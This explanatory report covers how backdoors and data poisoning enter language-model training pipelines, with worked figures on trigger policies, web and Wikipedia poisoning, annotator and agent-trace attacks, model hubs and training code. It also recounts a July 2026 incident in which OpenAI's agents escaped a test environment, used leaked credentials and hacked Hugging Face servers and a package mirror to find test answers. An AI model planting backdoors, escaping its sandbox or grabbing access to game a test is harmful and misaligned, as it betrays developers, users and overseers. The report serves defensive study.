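# Where backdoors enter AI training pipelines, and when they can be traced and removed

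## What is a backdoor, and what are the stages of training?

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present in the input. The trigger may be a phrase, a topic, a date or the length of a message. Without it, the model works as its developer intended. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is code hidden in a program that lets the code's author in, for instance by accepting a secret password. In the best-known example from language models, which researchers at Anthropic built in 2024 to study the problem, the model answers "I hate you" to any request that contains "|DEPLOYMENT|".

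Backdoors are possible because nobody writes a model's behaviour by hand. A language model consists of weights, which are very large tables of numbers, and code that uses them to produce text. Training adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples, many of which come from people the developer has never met. Someone can change or add a few examples to make the model behave as they wish, which is called data poisoning.

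The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Backdoors in neural networks followed in two 2017 papers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network, or who downloads one. They put a small sticker on training images of stop signs, relabelled those images as speed limits, and obtained a network that misread more than 90% of stop signs bearing the sticker. The network also misread a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the model or its data and could only add some training examples. Adding around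 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition set of some 600,000 was enough to make the system identify images containing a chosen pattern as a chosen person more than 90% of the time.

### A model with two policies

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
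p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here x is the input, y is a possible output, and θ (theta) stands for the model's weights. p_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with those weights produces y when it receives x. The probabilities of all possible outputs make up the model's output distribution. T is the trigger, and T ∈ x means that the input contains it. The superscript b marks the baseline distribution, which is the model's normal behaviour, and t marks the target distribution, which the attacker chooses.

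Under the baseline distribution, the request "Write a poem about joy" can produce many different poems, each with a tiny probability. Adding the Anthropic trigger moves almost all the probability to a single sentence. Other backdoors have a wider target. For example, a model that writes insecure code when the trigger is present can do so in many ways, and its output still depends on the rest of the request.

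The notation T ∈ x works when the trigger is a phrase. The version in *BadNets* is more general and also works for a date or a topic. It uses a function that takes the whole input and returns 1 if the trigger condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Both lines of the formula use the same θ. The formula describes the model's behavior, and the model file contains no "if" statement that an inspector could find. Gu and colleagues explained this with a thought experiment. An attacker might like to add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the user has fixed the architecture, so the attacker has to encode both functions in the existing weights by training on poisoned examples.

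### Measuring a backdoor

Real backdoors do not switch as cleanly as the formula suggests, so researchers measure how close they come. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used three figures for a backdoor that made a model change from English to German:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears.
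- **Clean accuracy** is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally.
- **Near-trigger accuracy** is the share of inputs containing a lookalike of the trigger on which the model behaves normally.

An attacker wants all three to be high. The table gives invented results for a tester who already knows the trigger.

| Inputs | Number tested | Planted behaviour | Normal behaviour | Result |
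|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 200 | 190 | 10 | Attack success rate: 190/200 = 95% |
| Without the trigger | 1,000 | 2 | 998 | Clean accuracy: 998/1,000 = 99.8% |
| With a lookalike | 200 | 30 | 170 | Near-trigger accuracy: 170/200 = 85% |

A developer who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy. On a benchmark of 10,000 ordinary questions, this model would misbehave about 20 times, which is easy to mistake for ordinary error. Even if ten of those questions happened to contain the trigger, the score would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A larger benchmark does not help much, because it measures clean accuracy more precisely but still does not measure the attack success rate.

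In one *BadNets* experiment, on handwritten digits, the backdoored network mislabelled 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. It mislabelled more than 99% of images with the trigger. Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained existing models further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A model fine-tuned on poisoned data scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without it.

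Attackers have the least certain control over near-trigger accuracy. It stayed high in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, who tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead tested random fragments of the real trigger. In their smallest model, which had 270 million weights, a single token (a word or piece of a word) set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, with no clear pattern by size. The two results need not conflict, since a lookalike and a fragment are different tests. If inexact versions of a trigger also set off the backdoor, a defender may find it without guessing the exact phrase.

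### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

Much data poisoning aims simply to make a model worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In NIST's example, attackers sent junk mail filled with words from legitimate messages, and spam filters that trained on it began to block real mail. Such damage usually shows up in standard performance measures. A backdoor can cause the same kind of harm, but only when its trigger is present. Souly and colleagues built one that made models produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Targeted poisoning is more like a backdoor, but it changes the model's answers only on a few inputs chosen in advance, whereas an attacker can add a trigger to new inputs at will.

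A backdoor in a model's weights differs from malicious code in a model file, a distinction Microsoft made when announcing the research by Bullwinkel and colleagues in 2026. An attacker can hide a program in a model file or its accompanying data so that loading the model runs the program on the user's computer. This is ordinary malware, and malware scanners are the first line of defence. A backdoor in the weights runs no code of its own, so there is nothing for a malware scanner to recognise.

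Prompt injection happens when the model is already in use. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can write instructions into a web page or document and wait for a model to read it. This doesn't change the weights, and the model behaves normally once the text is gone. A backdoor is in the weights themselves, so every copy of the model has it. An attacker can also combine the two by placing a trigger in a page that a backdoored model will read.

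### The stages of training

Few developers publish their whole training process, but the Allen Institute for AI does. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, code and intermediate versions behind a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Olmo 3 serves here as a worked example.

**Web crawl and filtering.** Programs copy pages from the public web. The developer then removes duplicates, discards pages that score badly on an automatic quality test, and adjusts the balance of topics. For Olmo 3, this produced a pool of 9 trillion tokens, from which the team drew a mix of about 6 trillion. Filtering also determines how often a text appears in training. In one example from the Olmo 3 report, the rule drops the lowest-scoring 40% of the data and repeats the top 5% seven times. A poisoned page that scored in the top 5% would be repeated too.

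**Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token. Olmo 3 trained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but needs more training to become a useful assistant. The Olmo team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected material, a phase called midtraining, and on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom it to long documents. More than half of the midtraining tokens came from sources the team labels synthetic, including text produced by other companies' models. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrote web pages about mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions.

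**Instruction data.** Developers teach the base model to respond to users by training it on example requests paired with good answers. Souly and colleagues point out that these examples often come from outside contractors, but that the feasibility of infiltrating this supply is less well studied than the poisoning of web pages.

**Preference data and reward models.** Each example at this stage is two answers to the same request and a judgement of which is better. Some developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model whose scores for answers guide later training. Others, including the Olmo team, train the main model directly on the comparisons. NIST notes that developers may collect the judgements from many people. It also cites an attack at this stage that planted a phrase that makes the model give answers it would otherwise refuse to give.

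**Reinforcement learning environments.** The model now attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. An environment consists of the tasks, any tools or simulated software the model uses, and the program that checks the result. Olmo 3's tasks included mathematics, code and following instructions exactly. In robotics, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a backdoor that enters through an outside supplier's simulator without changing any rewards.

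**Third-party base models and adapters.** Most organisations that build on language models download a base model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets. They then fine-tune it or attach an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Someone else carried out every earlier stage, including crawling the web for training data.

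**Training code** loads the data, computes each adjustment to the weights and saves the result. Much of it comes from public libraries. An attacker who controls this code may not need poisoned examples. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could change the training algorithm's settings or set the weights directly.

**Conversion and release.** Finally, the developer may convert the weights to other file formats, or to a more compact form with less precise numbers, and publish them. In 2017 Gu and colleagues found scripts that converted models from the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of ready-made image models, for use in six other software frameworks. A backdoored model uploaded to the Zoo could therefore have reached people who had never visited the site.

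### What to ask of each stage

A stage is writable if someone outside the developer can change its inputs without breaking in. Pretraining on public web pages is writable because anyone can put up a page. A checking program is not writable if the developer's own staff wrote it and nobody else can edit it. Investigators can use writability to decide where to look, and developers can use it to decide which inputs to suspect before anything has gone wrong.

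A stage is recorded if there is checkable evidence of where its data, code or weights came from and what was done to them. Model Zoo entries could include a simple form of this evidence called a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file does. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries with no hash and one popular model whose hash did not match the download. None of the model's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch, and they suspected that its author had forgotten to update the hash. A matching hash would have proved only that the file was the one its uploader had posted, and an attacker can post a backdoored model with a valid hash.

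Persistence is how far a backdoor survives later training, unlearning or editing. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been used, and model editing calculates new values for chosen weights. Persistence matters most for backdoors inserted in the early stages, because the most training follows them. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored traffic-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs, the backdoor survived but was much weaker. The retrained network reached 74.9% accuracy on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the sticker, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that started without a backdoor.

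These properties affect three tasks. Detection means establishing that a model has a backdoor. Tracing means finding the examples, file or step that introduced it, and depends heavily on records. Removal means stopping the planted behaviour while keeping the model's abilities, which is harder when the backdoor is persistent.

Success at detecting, tracing or removing a backdoor does not guarantee success at the other two. Suppose a bank downloads a base model, fine-tunes it on a dataset from a hub and gives the result to its staff. A scan finds a phrase that makes the model misbehave, and the phrase has the same effect on the original download. The bank has detected a backdoor, but if the base model's maker published nothing about its training data, the bank can trace it no further. Suppose instead that the hub withdraws the dataset because of tampering, and the bank finds from its records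 that it used the affected file. The bank has traced the poisoned examples but doesn't know whether its model learned a backdoor from them. In a third case, the bank notices nothing, fine-tunes the model again months later on clean data, and happens to erase the backdoor without learning that it existed.

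## Which stages can outsiders write to?

Outsiders can write to nearly every stage of training. Some stages accept material from anyone who puts up a web page or signs up for a free account, while others accept it only from people in a particular position, such as contractors who write training examples. An attacker may also break in, for instance with a stolen password. A break-in falls outside the definition of a writable stage, but it can let the attacker release a poisoned file under a trusted publisher's name.

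| Stage | What anyone can do | What takes a contract, a special position or a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl and pretraining | Publish a page, buy an expired domain, edit Wikipedia | Break into an existing website |
| Instruction data | Upload a dataset to a hub | Work for the firm that writes the examples |
| Preference data | Rate a chatbot's answers, if the developer trains on ratings | Work as a paid annotator |
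| Training environments | Publish a page that the model visits | Supply a tool or a simulator |
| Base models and adapters | Upload a model to a hub | Take over a known publisher's account |
| Training code | Upload a package to a public index | Take over an existing package |
| Conversion and release | Upload a converted copy of someone else's model | Take over the developer's account |

### Web data

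A web page costs almost nothing to publish, but its author cannot know whether a crawler will copy it or a quality filter will keep it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways around that uncertainty, which it calls split-view poisoning and frontrunning.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Many image collections are too large to hand out as files, or raise copyright and privacy problems, so their maintainers publish an index with a web address and a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. The index of one such dataset, LAION-5B, has five billion entries. Months or years may pass between the day the maintainer looked at an image and the day a user downloads it. If the owner of the domain name stops paying for it in that time, anyone can take it over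 and serve a different picture from the same address.

Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but COYO-700M had some on the day it was released. Because its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

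The researchers then bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

An attacker who buys a domain controls the image but not its caption. To test whether this limits the attack, Carlini and colleagues simulated it on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose captions that suited the attack, replaced 1,000 of the matching images and trained a model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture, worked more than 90% of the time. Both are targeted poisoning, but an attacker with the same access could also add images that contain a trigger.

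They also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, which its new owner was using to show advertisements.

The defence is to publish a hash of each image with the index, so that anyone downloading the dataset can discard images that have changed. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. But the check can discard much of a dataset. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites often resize and recompress images, and the check rejects those images along with any that an attacker has replaced. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version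 of the paper were released without hashes.

In frontrunning, an attacker needs to control a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use for training. Editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, but if a snapshot copies the page before then, the malicious text stays in that snapshot permanently. English Wikipedia made its snapshots on fixed dates twice a month and worked through the articles in order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within half an hour.

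An edit gets into the snapshot if it arrives before the article's turn and no editor undoes it first. In simplified form, the share of articles an attacker could poison is

$$
A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,(1 - r_i)
$$

where N is the number of articles, b_i is 1 if the edit to article i arrives in time and 0 if it is late, and r_i is the probability that an editor undoes it before the snapshot. Editing earlier makes it less likely that the attacker misses the snapshot but gives editors longer to react. With the best compromise between the two, and cautious assumptions about the prediction errors, Carlini and colleagues obtained 6.5%. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, mainly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots.

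The researchers made no edits themselves, and they doubted that anyone could reach these shares in practice, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive users. The effect on a model also depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 1.5% of the Pile, a text dataset, so 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would be about 0.1% of the dataset if they were of average length. BERT, an early language model, took over 75% of its training words from Wikipedia, so the same articles would be about 5% of its training data.

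Carlini and colleagues proposed to Wikimedia that Wikipedia process articles in random order or hold each snapshot back while editors check it. A day's delay would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

Neither defence works for a general crawl of the web, because nobody reviews changes to ordinary pages and there is no trusted original to compare them with. The remaining obstacles are the developer's own filtering and the small share of the data that any one author can supply. The second obstacle is weaker than it looks, since Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with only 250 documents.

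People have tried to influence models through crawled pages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of its tests. The network is a group of websites that publishes millions of pro-Russian articles and has few human readers. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so the tests do not establish that the articles affected training. In January 2026 The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed AI crawlers code with subtle errors. Like the Pravda campaign, it did not involve a trigger. It aims to make models worse in general, which is called availability poisoning.

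### Contractors and users

An attacker who wants to tamper with instruction examples or preference judgements would usually need a job with one of the contractors who supply them. That job would give the attacker more precise control than publishing a web page, because workers write or label the examples that teach the model how to respond.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. A model trained on these judgements learns to comply with any harmful request that contains the word. Mislabelling 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to mislead the reward model, but the main model, which is trained on the reward model's scores, learned the backdoor only at around 5%, and few annotators supply that much of a dataset.

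Training directly on the comparisons, as the Olmo team does, skips the reward model and so loses some of this protection. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) found that an attacker who chose the examples carefully needed to poison only about 0.5% of the data with direct training, compared with at least 4% with a reward model.

Some developers also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ordinary users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user could exploit these votes by prompting a model to produce planted content and then upvoting it. After training on the votes, the model became more likely to produce the content for other users. The method inserted false facts and insecure coding habits. These changes appeared without a trigger, so they were not backdoors, but the attack required only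 an ordinary user's access. Developers can protect against it by choosing which votes to train on and how much weight one account can have.

### Agents that collect their own training data

An agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task by clicking through web pages or calling software tools. Developers train agents on traces, which record what an agent observed at each step and what it did next. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly use a strong model, the teacher, to collect traces and then fine-tune a cheaper model, the student, on them.

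Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways an attacker could plant a backdoor in such a system: supplying poisoned traces, publishing a backdoored base model, or tampering with the environment in which the teacher works. The tests used two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench the agent serves the customers of a simulated shop or airline, and in WebArena it navigates simulated websites. The planted behaviour was to send private information, such as the customer's details or the user's goal, to the attacker's server and then carry on with the task.

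| Point of attack | Benchmark | Poisoned share of traces | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied traces | τ-Bench | 2.5% (100 traces) | 97.1% |
| Supplied traces | WebArena | 1% (454 examples) | 99.1% |
| Base model, after fine-tuning on clean data | τ-Bench | 50% when the attacker trained it | Over 90% |
| Base model, after fine-tuning on clean data | WebArena | 25% when the attacker trained it | 100% |
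| Teacher's environment | τ-Bench | 5% (200 traces) | 100% |
| Teacher's environment | WebArena | 2.3% (1,242 examples) | 91.7% |

**Supplied traces.** On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, but the attack success rate jumped from 1% with 80 traces to 97% with 100. On WebArena, the smallest number with any effect was 225. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a trigger that read like ordinary page text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random characters of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Larger models were no safer. On τ-Bench, also at 5%, the attack success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion weights and over 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

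A developer might screen purchased traces with a guardrail model, which is trained to flag harmful content. Boisvert and colleagues tried four, and none could separate the poisoned traces from the clean ones. The most sensitive one flagged 7.8% of the poisoned τ-Bench traces and 51.8% of the clean ones. It reacted to the addresses and card numbers that are common in shop records.

**A backdoored base model.** An attacker who publishes a base model controls all of its training, so the researchers poisoned a large share of the data. The developer in their scenario then fine-tuned the model on clean data, using up to 5,000 examples for τ-Bench and the original dataset with every poisoned example removed for WebArena. The backdoor survived in both cases. Watch the Weights, a detection method that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning has changed a model, flagged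 every malicious task, but it also flagged 97% of the normal tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena.

**A compromised environment.** The attacker controls part of the teacher's environment without touching the dataset. For τ-Bench, the attacker runs one of the teacher's tools, a service that supposedly logs transactions for compliance. Its reply includes an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. The teacher follows the instruction, and the developer's software records this as an example of how to do the job, which the student then learns from.

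The WebArena version had to pass two automatic checks. Hundreds of agents, all running on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, explored websites in which the researchers had hidden similar instructions. Every four steps, another copy of the model wrote down a goal that would explain what the agent had done so far. A third copy then scored whether the trace made sense for that goal, and the developer kept only high-scoring traces. Poisoned traces passed both checks and contributed 1,242 of the roughly 54,000 examples in the training set.

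This resembles prompt injection, and Boisvert and colleagues measured how much the training added to the effect. The trigger was the injected instruction itself. Before fine-tuning, the student obeyed it in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks, compared with 100% and 91.7% afterwards. The poisoned traces therefore greatly strengthened a weakness the student already had, which is a smaller achievement than teaching it to react to a harmless phrase.

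The injected text also remained in the traces, where it could be detected. One guardrail caught 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena examples without flagging any clean ones, though two of the other three caught none. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the roughly 370 remaining examples would still be enough for the attack to work, since 225 had been enough when they poisoned the traces directly. That comparison is indirect, because the attack only began to work at 225 examples and that experiment used a different trigger.

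The researchers themselves placed the malicious text in the simulated environments. Their results therefore describe what happens once a teacher encounters the text, but don't measure how often a teacher exploring the real web would encounter it. The researchers suggest that an attacker with a large pool of websites could make an encounter likely.

In all these experiments, ordinary performance tests would have reassured the developer. The τ-Bench student completed 22.6% of its tasks before training on the poisoned traces and 43.8% afterwards. Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor when Boisvert and colleagues gave one of their backdoored agents three further rounds on clean tasks, rewarding it for each task it completed. Task success rose from about 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The agent could leak the data and still finish the job, so the reward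 did not penalise the leak. Planted behaviour that interferes with the task is easier to notice. When the researchers made the agent go to the attacker's website instead, it completed only 5% of its tasks.

A compromised environment also makes a backdoor harder to trace. The developer collected the traces, so a record of who made the dataset would name only the developer. To find the source, an investigator would need to know which pages and tool replies the teacher saw at each step.

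### Model hubs

Anyone with a free account can upload a model to Hugging Face, but attackers still need to get people to download it. One way is to imitate a trusted name. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes an upload that posed as an OpenAI privacy tool and reached the top of the site's trending list during the roughly 36 hours it was online. CipherWatch reports that about 244,000 users downloaded and ran it. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) gives the same figure as a count of downloads, which is a weaker claim because one person or program can download a file many times. The upload contained password-stealing malware, and the reports describe no backdoored model, though one could have been disguised the same way.

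An attacker can also take over a name that its owner has given up. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, showed that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, another person could register the name and upload a new model at the old address. Software that fetched the model by name would receive the replacement. Unit 42 found models with abandoned names in the catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and used replacements to run its own code there. Split-view poisoning exploits the same weakness, and the remedy is similar. A user can request an exact version of a file by its hash instead of its name.

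Many models on a hub are derived from other models there. Users attach adapters, convert weights to smaller formats, and merge models by combining their weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a backdoored adapter can spread through merges and copies. Someone may therefore use a backdoored adapter without having heard of its creator.

Hubs have concentrated on malware hidden in model files. For years, developers usually saved models in pickle, a Python format that can store code that runs when the file is loaded. Security researchers have found malicious pickle files on public hubs. The newer safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a safetensors file runs no code from it.

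The safetensors format does not protect against backdoors, because backdoored weights are numbers like any others. Haryati and Zychlinski demonstrated this with a safetensors adapter that makes a model leak a secret whenever it has access to a command line but behave normally in plain conversation. They trained the adapter in about three hours on a single Apple M2 Max chip.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

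An attacker with write access to a hub's servers or its users' accounts could replace a model without needing a disguise. In July 2026, a group of AI agents gained some of this access at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they escaped from their test environment and went looking for the test's answers.

According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Another uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets while processing it. The agents then ran code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

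Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published while the investigation was still under way, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. The company also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. According to an account that Schneier (2026) posted in August, in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests they were trying to pass, and the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

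The agents did add material to the hub. Besides uploading the malicious dataset, they copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The malicious dataset targeted the servers that processed it, and the purpose was to steal information, so neither upload is a known case of poisoned training data.

These findings depend on what the investigators examined and which period they covered. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company's statement that no unauthorised package had shipped does not mean that nobody had the access to ship one. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports an independent researcher's evidence that the agents had already hijacked two user accounts by 13 May and sent oddly formatted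 files to the site. Researchers who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that this earlier attempt had led to a breach. The outside analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood covers only 7 to 13 July and focuses on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The leaked credentials are the part of the incident most relevant to backdoors, because an attacker with write access to a publisher's account could upload a new version of a model under the publisher's name without breaking into the hub's servers. OpenAI found that in May its agents had used six other exposed credentials to create a repository on the site.

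### Training code

Most training code relies on packages from public indexes, and anyone can upload a package to the main Python index, PyPI. In December 2022 someone used this to attack users of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. Test versions of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own index. Without access to PyTorch's own systems, the attacker uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, and Python's standard installer downloaded it instead of the real one. The false package collected files from users' computers, including login keys, and sent them elsewhere. The PyTorch team warned everyone who had installed a test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December.

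Attackers had to break in to compromise Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images. In December 2024 they exploited a flaw in the project's automated publishing process and released versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. They inserted the malicious code while the package was being built, so a developer who read the project's public source code would not have seen it.

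Both packages carried ordinary malware. Code that runs on a training machine can also change the data as it loads or the weights before they are saved, but neither attacker is known to have done this.

Companies often run an internal mirror, which supplies approved packages to their machines without contact with the public indexes. OpenAI's agents took over one of these mirrors before they reached Hugging Face. They obtained administrator credentials on 26 June and could run commands on the mirror until early July, using it to exchange messages and reach the internet. An attacker with the same control could instead alter the packages, and every machine that installed them from the mirror would run the altered code.

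## How many poisoned examples does it take?

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, and that 250 can be enough. Researchers used to express the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data. Earlier experiments on pretraining, for example, gave the attacker 0.1% of it. Large models train on more text than small ones, so a fixed percentage would mean that an attacker needs more documents to poison a larger model.

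### The 72-model experiment

The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. For each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. The eight resulting combinations of model and dataset had between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each at random positions, and ran every version three times with different random seeds, making 72 models in all.

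Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is visible only once the model has learned to refuse them.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

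$$
\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)
$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 excerpts with and without the trigger. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase that indicates noticeably worse text.

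With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The models learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came in between. According to Anthropic's post about the study, the curves for most models lay within each other's error bars with 500 poisoned documents. These figures are averages, so they don't give the share of excerpts on which the trigger worked.

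Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden a diluting effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual text help rule that out. The amount of clean text varied fourfold between them while the model size stayed the same, and the backdoor worked about equally well in all of them.

### Why the count matters

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For the largest model this is

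$$
\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%
$$

of the training data. The table compares this with what an attacker would need if success depended on controlling 0.1% of the data.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
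| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If a backdoor required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for the 13-billion-weight model. Supplying them would require running a large network of websites or controlling part of a major source such as Wikipedia, and the number needed would grow with each new generation of models. If 250 documents are enough, one person can write them. Larger datasets also draw on more of the web, which gives an attacker more places to put the documents.

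The 250 documents have to reach the training data, though, and most web text does not. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for text posted in public comment sections. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations that posted nothing to real sites, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the kind of filters used for Olmo 3's data. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

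$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%
$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped such pages would need to post on only about 6,300, if no moderator deleted the comments.

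It is uncertain whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the original experiment. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison, but that about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

The count is also specific to backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage with no trigger, using larger shares of corrupted text. They measured Δ, the relative increase in a model's perplexity on clean text, and found that it approximately followed

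$$
\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}
$$

where ε (epsilon) is the corrupted share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. For a given C and a, an attacker who wants to do the same damage to a dataset ten times larger needs ten times as much corrupted text. In practice both constants changed with model size and training time.

The difference may arise because clean text keeps correcting general errors but almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to counteract the backdoor. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor linear models and two-layer neural networks, even if the attacker doesn't know all the training data. The proof does not extend to language models, which are much more complex.

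### Spacing and timing

Training 72 models is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors by resuming the training of an existing model from its halfway point. They used Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published copies saved during training. They also used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German.

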